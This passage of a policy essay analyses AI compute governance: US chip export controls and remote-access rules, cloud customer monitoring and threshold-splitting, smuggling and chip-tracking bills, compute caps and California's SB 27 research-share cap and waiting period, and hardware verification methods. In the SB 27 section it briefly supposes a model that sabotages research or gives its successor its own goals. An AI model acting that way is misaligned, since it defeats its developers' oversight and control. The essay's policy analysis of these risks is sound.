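| A company in China, for H200s or weaker chips shipped from the US | Licence, decided case by case on the January conditions |
| A company in China, for stronger chips | Licence, normally refused |
| A Chinese company's branch in another country | Licence, normally refused |
| A data centre abroad that rents large amounts of compute to Chinese companies | Licence, decided case by case |
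| A buyer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence, unless the buyer or its parent is based in the US and the exporter files reports |

The rule in the third row dates from 2023, but the collapse of the Diffusion Framework left exporters unsure whether it still applied. BIS guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that it did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The odd result is that ByteDance, on paper, has a better chance of buying H200s for a data centre in Beijing than for one in Malaysia.

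### Renting chips from abroad

For four years the controls mainly concerned where chips went and who owned them. A company in Shanghai could lawfully rent thousands of advanced chips in Malaysia and train a model on them over the internet, although it could not import the same chips. This was a large gap, because chips do the same work when used remotely.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed much of the remote-access loophole on 19 November. A data centre anywhere now needs a licence for advanced American chips if it provides "significant" compute to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its top speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H200 scores about 990 ×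 16, or 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s. At 30 percent of top speed, those chips would need about 17 months to perform 10²⁵ operations and 14 years to perform 10²⁶, so the threshold is well below the scale of a frontier training run.

Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days from that date to obtain a licence, so nobody can yet measure the effect. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for social media users. ByteDance runs one of the world's largest recommender systems and also trains large AI models. The same chips can do both, so someone will have to check which one a rented cluster is being used for.

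### What a cloud company can see and report

Cloud providers can check a customer's identity much as banks do before opening an account, by finding out who owns the customer, who runs it and what it says it wants the chips for. The 2023 executive order called for American cloud companies to verify foreign customers in this way. The November rule requires data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to investigate direct and indirect ownership, because a Chinese company could otherwise rent chips through a subsidiary with a local name.

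Once a customer's work is running, the cloud provider sees more than a bank would. Ansari lists the type and number of chips, the hours used, the network layout, the power draw and the traffic between machines, all of which providers already record for billing or fraud detection. Software has used signals like these to identify AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. But those customers weren't trying to hide anything, and researchers have not systematically tested the method on customers who disguise their work. The provider can collect these signals without reading the customer's data or code, so it would know that someone was training a large model but not what the model could do.

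Egan and Heim have proposed that cloud providers add up each customer's chip-hours and send a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold. If the threshold were 10²⁶ operations, reaching it would take about 94 million hours on H100 chips running at 30 percent of top speed, and a warning at half the threshold would come at about 47 million hours. A customer who divided the work equally among three providers would use about 31 million hours at each and trigger no warning.

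Ansari considers this kind of splitting the main weakness of identity checks, because no provider sees the others' records. The November rule adds up capacity across linked data centres, but unconnected providers could each stay below the threshold. The rule will probably restrict training more than inference, because spreading one training run over unconnected sites is slow and awkward, whereas each site can run inference on its own copy of the model.

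Identity checks are also the access control best suited to the second aim. A government could require them for every large customer, American or foreign, and use the reports to find developers that had ignored their safety duties.

### Smuggling and the chip-location bills

Licences and identity checks do little to stop people who lie on the forms. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of AI chips to China, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that prosecutors accused one of the three, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, of diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Since 2024, American officials have been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company that bought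 large numbers of Nvidia chips.

At an assumed $30,000 a chip, $2.5 billion buys about 83,000 chips, with roughly the computing capacity of Huawei's whole site at Horinger. The $2.5 billion is also slightly more than Nvidia's licensed sales to China in their best quarter. If the charge is accurate, smuggling has been large enough to matter, but a prosecution covers only the scheme that investigators found, so the total can't be estimated from it.

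Congress has responded with the Chip Security Act, which would make the Commerce Department require, within a year of enactment, that exported AI chips come with some means of detecting diversion. The department could choose among inspections, statements from the buyer and location signals from the chips. Nvidia's trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's engineers and lobbyists may be less doubtful. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said company representatives had told him privately that they could do it.

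Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the version a House committee passed in March allows "periodic" inspections, which would give a dishonest owner time to remove incriminating items before inspectors arrived. She is right that surprise matters, and the department could still require unannounced inspections when it writes the detailed rules.

On 8 December negotiators added the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act, which covers chip sales, and the Match Act, which covers chipmaking machines. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reported the next day that both chambers still had to vote. Bloomberg expected them to pass the controls within days. The Senate unanimously passed a separate bill in May to reward whistleblowers who report chip smuggling,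 according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office.

### What the controls have changed

China has far less computing power for AI than the United States. Epoch AI puts the US share at about 72 percent and China's at about 10 percent, a ratio of about seven to one. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) puts the ratio at nine to one. Counting chips by location leaves out the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, so their disadvantage in the computing power they can use has probably been smaller.

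Chinese models lag American ones by much less than these ratios might suggest. Parrack puts the American lead in AI research at a few months. That estimate covers Chinese developers in general, not just those such as DeepSeek that let anyone download their models. But DeepSeek came close to the level of OpenAI's o1 within months, which suggests that the lag for open models has been similar.

Part of the explanation is that the compute each laboratory has matters more than the national total. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability tenfold a year, a laboratory can make up that disadvantage in about six and a half months. If they halve it every eight months, catching up takes over 14 months. A lag of a few months is therefore at or below the low end of the range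 expected from compute alone, and distillation, theft and published research probably help explain why it isn't longer.

It is harder to say how much of either gap the export controls caused. The United States would have led in computing power without them, because the five American cloud companies that own most of the world's AI compute would have bought enormous numbers of chips anyway. But the controls clearly prevented some purchases. If buyers in China could have ordered the chips they wanted, Chinese companies would not have gone to the trouble of renting computing power in Malaysia, and smugglers would have had no business.

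In 2026, Washington relaxed its limit on the H200 and Beijing imposed one. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong have about seven times the computing capacity of Horinger. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales can't include all of them, because that would imply a price of only $4,000 each. China's shortage of these chips is now partly Beijing's choice. But Beijing restricts imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, and four years of American controls gave it a strong reason to want to do so.

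The controls have probably widened the gap in compute between American and Chinese developers, though nobody has established by how much. Their effect on models looks smaller. Chinese models are a few months behind, so the controls cannot have delayed them by more than that unless Chinese developers would otherwise have been ahead.

### Lost sales, Chinese chips and allies

At the rate of its best quarter, Nvidia's licensed sales to China would come to almost $10 billion a year. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November, argued that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". While chips are scarce, the loss is smaller than the sales figure, because Nvidia can use the same factory capacity to make chips for other customers. The January rule was based on the same assumption,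 since it required exporters to show that sales to China would not delay American orders.

A stronger version of Huang's argument is that Chinese companies cut off from Nvidia will buy from Huawei, whose chips will improve with the extra money and users until America can no longer restrict China's supply. Something like this is happening at Horinger, though so far on a small scale, and the controls on chipmaking equipment and memory are partly meant to slow such progress. Offering to sell chips didn't preserve China's dependence either. China held the H200s at the border when the United States offered them, though Huang might fairly answer that the offer came three years too late.

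The controls have strained American alliances. Partners' protests helped to end the Diffusion Framework, and the November rule lists five countries, several of them friendly to the United States, as places where diversion is likely. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions. The rule also favours American companies. A Malaysian cloud company needs a licence to buy chips for a site in Malaysia, while an American competitor with a site there only needs its supplier to file reports.

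Supporters of location checks think the checks would reduce all of these problems. The CAIS Action Fund, a group that lobbies for AI safety, argues that BIS must currently choose between broad limits, which drive buyers to Chinese chips, and generous sales, which make smuggling easier. If officials could confirm that a chip was still in Malaysia, they could approve more sales there. This seems right about smuggling, but a location check can't show whether a customer in Shanghai is using the chip remotely.

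### Chips in return for safety commitments

Governments could also offer access to chips as a reward. BIS took a small step in this direction in 2024, when it let data centres in some countries qualify in advance to receive chips by meeting strict standards for physical and computer security. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* explains that approved sites could receive chips under one general authorisation instead of many separate licences. The standards protected chips and models from theft but did not require testing models for dangerous abilities.

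Belfield would add that requirement through his proposed treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, under which an international agency would certify each importing country's regulation of frontier AI. Governments would first give each chip a unique identity and register it, then track it from owner to owner with random audits, and later add security features to the chips. Finally, they would tie chip supply to the agency's safety rules. He expects the process to take years or decades.

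A country could apply the same bargain to its own developers. A developer that refused a risk assessment before a large training run would lose the right to assemble a large cluster. Access control could then be used against unsafe development by anyone, including American laboratories, which the export controls do not restrict.

For the international version to work, the supplier countries would have to sell to a rival that complied. The United States is not close to doing this. It normally refuses to sell China its best chips whatever safeguards the buyer offers, and when it agreed to sell the H200, it asked for no commitments on model safety in return. Chinese negotiators might also doubt that Washington would keep supplying China after a change of president, given how often the terms have changed since 2022.

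For a threat to cut off supply to work, buyers would also have to need the chips. A supplier can't take back what it has already sold, but the world's stock of AI compute is growing so fast that old purchases soon become a small share of it. If the total keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, a country that holds 10 percent of it and receives no more chips will hold 4 percent after one year and 1.6 percent after two. The threat would be serious for any country that couldn't make enough advanced chips of its own, and China is the country most likely to manage that.

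## Caps on how much compute may be used

A threat to cut off chips has little effect on an American company that already has plenty of them and may run them continuously on whatever research it likes. A compute cap would limit that use. Governments could cap the computing power used in a single training run, the size of a cluster, the total supply of AI computing power, or the share of a company's computing power used for research.

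### Runs, clusters, supply and shares

In November 2025, researchers at MIRI drafted an international agreement, to be led by the United States and China, with one of the strictest proposed caps on training runs. The agreement would forbid training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, or using more than 10²³ for post-training. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need oversight. The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example used 36 times the 10²⁴ limit, and GPT-6 Astra used about 940 times.

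The same draft would require anyone with more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, to keep them in a registered and monitored facility. At 30 percent of top speed, 16 H100s need 24 days to perform 10²² operations and almost seven years to perform 10²⁴. A cluster small enough to be exempt from registration is therefore too slow to exceed the main limit in any useful time.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, design a "Compute Pause Button", a worldwide system for stopping training runs above a threshold. They don't commit to a number, but they cite 10²⁵ operations for a run and 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster as typical of regulatory proposals. Some of their mechanisms would be built into the hardware, such as chips that stop after a set number of operations or need a licence to keep running. They admit that some of this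 hardware is not ready yet.

The two figures are poorly matched. A cluster with a top speed of 10²⁰ operations per second has about 100,000 H100s. Running at 30 percent of that speed, it performs 10²⁵ operations in four days and about 9.5 × 10²⁶ in a year, slightly more than GPT-6 Astra took. A cap on cluster size alone would slow a training run, giving inspectors more time to notice it, but would not limit the total compute it used.

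A limit on total supply is cruder. The blog Continuations proposes that the United States and China agree on how many gigawatts of new data centres may be built. It argues that recursive self-improvement needs so much extra capacity that even a coarse agreement would delay it significantly. A moratorium on new data centres has a similar effect within one country or county, whether its supporters fear AI or higher electricity bills. If AI computing power would otherwise grow 2.5-fold in a year, stopping all additions for that year would leave it at 40 percent of the level it would have reached.

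A real moratorium would achieve less than that. Owners could fit existing buildings with newer chips that do more work per watt, and developers could build in the next county or country. A supply cap also takes computing power from hospitals and weather forecasters, while an AI company can still move its remaining chips from serving customers to research.

A cap on the research share prevents that move. The company can buy as many chips and sell as much inference as it likes, but it may use only a set percentage of its computing power to make better models. Most American proposals for pacing now include such a cap, either alone or with other measures.

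### Banning traits, or stopping altogether

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar took a different approach in September 2026 with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. The bill would also outlaw systems with any listed "precursor" trait.

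A list of forbidden traits is closer to what the sponsors fear than a limit on operations is, and better algorithms don't make it outdated. But officials can test for those traits, as for any ability, only after a model has been trained, whereas they can count compute during training. The two methods could be used together, with a cap to slow development and a list to define the traits at which it must stop.

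California legislators introduced a package of bills in December that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Mowshowitz identifies one of the new bills, SB 11, as an outright moratorium.

Many supporters of pacing dislike pauses. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to halt progress and resume it later in a worse position. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues more specifically that a pause may use up time at the wrong level of ability. A year with models good enough to study and to help with safety research is worth more than a year with weaker ones, so the essay recommends limits on research compute that tighten or loosen as abilities change. Amodei, who wants speed limits in law, also rejects a pause. Leicht adds that nobody yet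 knows what pacing would mean in practice. That complaint was fair in November but is somewhat less so now that there is a bill.

### California's SB 27

State Senator Josh Becker and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, presented SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. Newsweek names the sponsors as Bonta and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project. The most detailed account so far is *Analyzing SB 27*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who write for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and wants it to slow down. They advised the Secure AI Project on the bill but have published a long list of its faults.

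The main rules would apply to a "very large frontier developer", meaning a company that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months, including compute and staff pay, and has trained at least one model using more than 10²⁵ operations. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill would target five companies.

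From 1 April 2027, such a company could use no more than a fixed percentage of its compute for frontier research, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents that do research. The company would also have to wait a fixed period before using a new model to automate its own research. The percentage and the waiting period are both still blank in the bill, so nobody can yet say how much it would slow research.

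From July 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services could limit the rate of progress in other ways or require a minimum share of compute for safety. Focal News reports that the office would adjust the caps every quarter. The companies would publish monthly reports on how they divide their compute, though independent checks of the reports would not begin until October 2028. The attorney general could seek fines of up to $1 million per violation per day or, if higher, a percentage of worldwide revenue that the bill also leaves blank.

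Of the three invented developers in the section on thresholds, the law would cover Alder and Birch but not Cedar. Birch could escape the law fairly easily because, as Lifland and colleagues point out, only research on models above 10²⁵ operations counts towards the $1 billion. Birch spends $1.2 billion on research in all, and if it moved $250 million of that to smaller models, it would no longer be a very large frontier developer.

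Some staff at the companies that SB 27 would slow down have welcomed it. Mowshowitz reports support from Jason Wolfe and Leo Gao at OpenAI and Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind, who hopes Google will back the bill. The commentator known as Roon was less sure, particularly about the cap on the research share. Mowshowitz endorses SB 27 but says he would not have done so a year ago, because he would have worried too much about officials applying it badly.

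The timetable may be the hardest part to achieve. California's legislature begins its main work on 4 January, and an ordinary statute passed in 2027 would take effect the following January. Starting in April requires a two-thirds vote in both houses. Congress could also override the law, as the draft Great American AI Act would.

### Fourteen days or ninety

The waiting period in SB 27 starts at the last change to a model's parameters. Until it ends, the company may train the model further, test it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security work. It may not use the model to automate frontier research, or use the model's output to improve the company's architectures or training methods. Further training restarts the waiting period, but a company could set aside a frozen copy and let the period end for that copy.

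Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. Amodei proposes that legislation require 60 to 90 days. In August, the AI Futures Project suggested about nine months in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

One way to compare these periods is by how much training methods improve while the company waits. At Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold gain in training efficiency each year, methods become 9 percent more efficient in 14 days, 46 percent in 60 days and 76 percent in 90. In nine months they become 5.6 times as efficient. On this measure, a 14-day wait hardly slows research. It gives the company useful time to test a model before relying on it, but a careful company might take about that long anyway.

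A fixed wait has more effect as progress speeds up. If AI systems came to do in one month what now takes a year, a 90-day wait would keep the company's research tools behind its best model by about three years of progress at today's pace. The wait weakens the feedback that drives recursive self-improvement, because each model must wait before it can help build the next. Another benefit, according to Lifland and colleagues, is that a model that wanted to sabotage research, or to give its successor its own goals, would get the chance later.

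A share cap, by contrast, slows research from the day the cap takes effect, whether or not AI is doing the work. In the forum post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge caps to be about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would combine the two if politics allowed. SB 27 includes both.

However, the bill has a gap. A start-up that rents a covered company's newest model could use it for AI research without a waiting period and without adding to that company's research share. The covered company might then obtain the results through a sale, a partnership or a published paper.

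### The estimate of a one-year delay

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) of the AI Futures Project "roughly estimate" that a 15 percent cap on research compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean a period when AI systems do the research and each generation speeds up the next. Their definition of research includes any computing that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer.

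In their invented example of what a disclosure might look like, a company uses 64 percent of its compute for such research, 19 percent for serving customers, 4 percent for safeguards against misuse and 4 percent for other research. The rest is idle or unaccounted for after rounding. No company has published real figures.

The example still shows how the estimate depends on the size of the cut and on how research speed scales with compute. Going from 64 to 15 percent cuts research compute by a factor of 4.3. If research speed is proportional to the square root of compute, progress slows to about 48 percent of its former pace. An advance that was 12 months away would then take about 25 months, a delay of about 13 months.

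The square root is a common assumption, and there is some reasoning behind it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Tadepalli reasons that researchers need chips to test their ideas, and that chips are of little use without good ideas. Cutting compute 4.3-fold while leaving labour unchanged would slow progress to 52 percent of its old pace. But AI agents increasingly supply the labour, and they run on the same chips. If agents did all of it and their number also fell 4.3-fold, progress would fall in direct proportion to compute, because the exponents on compute and labour add up to one.

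The table is an illustration, not a forecast. It shows how long the cap would delay an event that would otherwise happen 12 months after the cap begins. The third row uses the AI Futures Project's rule of thumb that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast.

| How pace depends on research compute | Pace after a cut from 64% to 15% | Delay | Delay if the share was 40% before the cap |
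|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 0.45, labour unchanged | 52% | 11 months | 7 months |
| Square root | 48% | 13 months | 8 months |
| Power of 0.7 (tenfold compute, fivefold speed) | 36% | 21 months | 12 months |
| In direct proportion | 23% | 39 months | 20 months |

A delay of about a year is therefore a reasonable guess if the explosion is a year away and companies spend about two-thirds of their compute on research. The starting date matters as much as the formula. One member of the AI Futures Project has a median forecast of May 2027 for AI that outperforms human AI researchers. Under the square-root assumption, a cap starting in January would delay that by only about five months, although it would also slow later progress.

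*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) suggests a different calculation. It predicts that if compute grows half as fast, the length of task that AI can complete will also grow half as fast. A share cap cuts research compute once and then leaves it to grow as before, so on this model the company falls behind once and then advances at its old rate. If the relevant compute grows 4.3-fold a year, as training compute has, the setback is one year. If it grows 2.5-fold a year, as recent chip sales have, the setback is 19 months. The supporting experiment compared models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, which is thin evidence about a whole industry.

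Larsen and Dean don't think a year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use that year to put something more durable in place. Lifland and colleagues also say that SB 27 might, "quite optimistically", gain a year.

### Where the freed compute goes

Under a share cap, a company would shift the compute it can't use for research to other uses. In Larsen and Dean's example, the share for customers rises from 19 to 51 percent, and safeguards and safety research get 11 percent each. Customers would get cheaper or better service from existing models, which makes a share cap more politically acceptable than a pause.

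An earlier AI Futures Project proposal set minimum shares for certain uses of compute instead of a cap on the total. A company would have to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for everything else. To avoid arguments over what counts as safety research, the company would have to publish nearly all code and results from the 25 percent. It could still use that share for capability research, but its rivals would benefit from the published work.

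Safety research may not need to take any compute from capability research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, models a laboratory that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, taking compute from customers for early safety work cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 51 percent, or from 25 percent to 14 percent, depending on the chance assumed at full speed. The best rule he tested that also cuts capability research does less than one percentage point better.

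Gan's results seriously challenge the case for a cap, but they depend on how he set up the model. His regulator may not delay any capability beyond a deadline, which rules out large slowdowns. He also assumes that using compute for safety research reliably lowers risk. If safety depends more on people having time to think, or on legislatures having time to act, extra compute is a poor substitute for delay. SB 27 gives the Office of Emergency Services the power to require a minimum safety share, and that power would fit Gan's results better than the cap does.

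### Better methods within the cap

Caps on training runs become weaker as methods improve. If methods become ten times more efficient each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations to train today will fit within the MIRI researchers' limit in two years. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel lower the limit as this happens. They suggest testing models for broad ability and lowering the limit whenever a model reaches a given score with less compute than before. The MIRI researchers would also ban the research that produces better methods.

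How fast AI methods would improve under a cap depends on how much compute it takes to develop new ones. In 2025 Peter Barnett of MIRI listed 36 innovations used in pre-training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two well-documented models, and estimated how much compute each took to develop. About half would have been possible even under a cap of eight H100s, or under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2 in 2019. He concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

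This counts each innovation equally, though, and a few large ones may matter more than dozens of small ones. Among innovations that took substantial resources, the amount needed also roughly doubled each year, so a cap might stop more of them in future. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the methods with the largest gains help more as training runs get bigger. A company confined to small runs could still invent such a method, but it would benefit less and might not notice that the method was any good.

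Tadepalli is more optimistic about caps. METR attributed about 80 percent of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. He argues that a company whose researchers had become more productive would have bought more research compute to match, and that accounting for this brings AI's share below half. If he is right, research compute contributed more to the acceleration than METR thought, and limiting it would do more good. But he infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, not from records of its purchases.

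A share cap holds back algorithmic progress in a way that a limit on the size of training runs doesn't, because it also restricts experiments. At the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, final training runs took less than a quarter of spending on research compute, so a limit on run size leaves the rest free for finding better methods.

### Research with exempt models

SB 27 loses some of this advantage because its cap and waiting period cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Lifland and colleagues consider this threshold the bill's most serious flaw. A company that has to wait several months before using its best model for research could train a new one just under the threshold and use that immediately. They think methods already improve fast enough for the new small model to beat the old large one.

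If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold a year, a model trained today with 10²⁵ operations matches one that took about 1.8 × 10²⁵ three months ago, or 5.6 × 10²⁵ nine months ago. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶, so a nine-month wait might leave the company with a model no better than one it could train this week with 10²⁵ operations. That training would take about four days on 100,000 H100s.

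The cap would also be much weaker if companies could keep experiments out of the research share by running them on small models. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or rewriting the exemption. Removing it should do little harm to start-ups, because the law's $1 billion spending test already excludes them.

### What happens when a cap lifts

Opponents of slowing down have long warned that a cap on compute will lead to a sudden jump in AI progress when it ends or somebody breaks it, because while it lasts, chips accumulate and researchers collect ideas they aren't allowed to test.

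*Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes a detailed version of this objection, though it is broadly sympathetic to slowing down. It criticizes the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", under which the United States and China would pause progress in software from about 2030 while continuing to build computing power. Compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If ten times the compute means five times the speed, an intelligence explosion that began after the deal collapsed would run 25 times as fast in 2033 and about 600 times as fast in 2040. An explosion that would have lasted a year would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

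Plan A aims to deter this by having each country put its data centres where the other could destroy them in response to cheating. Forethought doubts that governments would detect cheating within days, or destroy the data centres if they did. A president would have to wreck much of the economy at once over a danger that some advisers would dispute.

The essay's alternative is to freeze hardware and let software advance slowly, so that a smaller burst of progress could follow if the deal fails. A hardware freeze is also easier to reverse, since a government can permit more chips later but will find it very hard to destroy chips already in use. However, software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and large models that reason in readable text may be safer than small ones that reason in forms people can't follow. Forethought leans towards starting with the hardware freeze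 but isn't sure.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* questions whether progress would catch up at all. Impressive systems attract researchers and money, which produce the next systems. A pause interrupts that cycle, leaving the industry smaller when work resumes than it would otherwise have been. This seems plausible for a long, industry-wide pause, but less convincing for a share cap, which lets companies keep selling their products and raising money.

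A share cap stores up less progress than Plan A, but it is easier to reverse. Suppose a company's total compute grows 2.5-fold a year, and California lifts a 15 percent cap after two years. The company could return to 64 percent as soon as it was willing to take chips away from customers. Its research compute would jump 4.3-fold, to 6.25 times what it was before the cap. By the same rule of thumb, research would run about 3.6 times as fast as before the cap, though most of that gain would have happened without one. SB 27's quarterly adjustments would let the state avoid the sudden change by raising the percentage in steps, but they wouldn't help if a court struck the law down or Congress overrode it.

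### China and the nine-to-one lead

A cap in California would not bind anyone in China. If American laboratories run at half speed and Chinese ones don't, the Chinese laboratories will eventually take the lead, and the risk from careless development will move abroad.

Parrack, who also writes for Forethought, replies that America's real advantage is its nine-to-one lead in compute, not its few months' lead in research. He estimates that a leading American laboratory's 3.5-fold advantage in compute makes its research about 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart's when their models are equally good. The American laboratory could therefore give up some of its lead, spend the time on safety and security, and then match Chinese research with a fraction of its own compute. If the two countries' models stayed equally good, America could still run about nine times as many of them. If China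 put half its compute into research and America matched that amount, America would have 17 times as much compute as China left for everything else.

He also thinks slowing down might be less of a disadvantage than it appears. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of them. A lead is also worth little if China can steal it, and American companies need time to improve their security.

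The argument works for a moderate cap but is weaker for a strict one. If both laboratories initially spent 64 percent of their compute on research, the American one could cut its share to about 18 percent before its research compute fell to the Chinese laboratory's level. At 15 percent, it would have 82 percent as much research compute as the Chinese laboratory and, on the square-root assumption, would be about 9 percent slower. A Chinese government that pooled the country's compute in one project would do better still, because several competing companies share America's nine-to-one advantage.

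The American lead in time could also disappear quickly. If Chinese laboratories are four months behind and keep advancing at the old American rate, while American laboratories slow to 48 percent of that rate, the Chinese would catch up in about eight months, before a one-year delay ended.

Chinese developers probably couldn't keep up that rate, though, because some of their progress comes from American work. Lifland and colleagues argue that if American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have weaker models to distil and fewer new methods to steal. A developer that relies on copying slows down as it catches up, because there is less left to copy. How much this would protect the American lead depends on how much of China's progress is its own, which nobody outside the Chinese laboratories knows.

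## Checking how much compute is used, and for what

A cap works only if someone can tell when a company exceeds it. In an April 2026 survey of 20 ways to govern AI through hardware, Ansari found that the EU's AI Act, the 2023 US executive order and Britain's voluntary scheme all relied on developers' own compute figures. None had an independent technical way to confirm that the figures were accurate or that developers had disclosed every large run.

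Outside estimates of training compute are too rough to reliably check what developers report. If a developer trained a model with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations but reported 9 × 10²⁵, a figure that would exempt it from the three American state laws, outside estimates couldn't prove the report wrong.

California trusts companies first and checks them later. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, describes the law as a way to produce evidence while nobody yet knows what stricter rules should require. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the reasons for them, and government bodies have powers to verify what the companies say. So far, this verification is much less developed than the reliance on companies. According to the study, California's first decisions are likely to shape its policy for years, including which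 companies the rules cover, how detailed their frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports. The study also finds that the state needs stronger outside evaluators, fuller information about serious incidents and a response to recursive self-improvement.

### Four things to find out

An official who doesn't want to rely on a company's word may need to find out where the chips are, how much computing they did, whether they were training a model or serving one, and whether the work made models more capable. Each of these is harder to establish than the one before. Enforcing an export control mainly requires knowing where the chips are. Enforcing a threshold of 10²⁶ operations also requires knowing how much computing they did, and a cap on research compute like the one in SB 27 requires all four.

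The table gives Ansari's ratings of the main methods. "Usable now" means working systems or prototypes exist, "near-term" means only engineering remains, and "needs research" means the idea is plausible but has no working prototype.

| What an official wants to know | Method | Readiness in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Chip registry; location checks by software | Near-term |
| How much they ran | Cloud providers' records; power meters | Usable now, but coarse |
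| | Meters built into chips | Needs research |
| Whether they trained or served a model | Sorting jobs by power and network use | Usable now if the owner cooperates |
| | Re-running samples of the training | Needs research |
| Any of these | Inspectors on site | Usable now, but labour-intensive |

The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and chipmakers or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in private. The survey doesn't rate any method for judging whether research has advanced AI capabilities. The most detailed proposal for such a method appeared seven months later.

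### Finding the chips

A chip registry would only have to start with a few plants, since fewer than two dozen made chips finer than the 14-nanometre generation in 2023. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) suggests a simpler version, in which the leading chip producers hand over their production and sales records. Officials would compare the total compute in those records with what known projects declare, then use satellite images and electricity data to look for the rest.

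The comparison has to be very accurate. Suppose the records show 5 million H100s in a country and the declared data centres hold 4.8 million. The missing 200,000 are only 4 percent of the total, but at 30 percent of top speed they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 20 days.

A location check can confirm that a registered chip is still where its owner says it is. A trusted server sends the chip a request that only that chip can answer, using a secret key stored inside it, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a signal from a server in Singapore to a chip in Shanghai and back would take at least 25 milliseconds. A chip in Malaysia could reply within a few milliseconds. A slow reply doesn't by itself prove that a chip has been moved, because ordinary networks cause delays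 too. Researchers cited by Ansari estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

### Measuring how much they ran

A site's electricity use limits how much computing the site can have done, but it is a poor guide to any one job at a large site. Training the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, which is less than 0.02% of the power capacity of Colossus 2. Ansari also found no published study of how often someone using power readings would mistake other computing for AI training.

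Cloud companies' billing records are more precise, but they don't cover developers that own their chips. A meter inside the chip would cover those developers as well as cloud customers. The H100 already has counters that track operations, memory use and power. But Nvidia designed them for debugging and software can access them, so they are reliable only if the chip's owner is honest.

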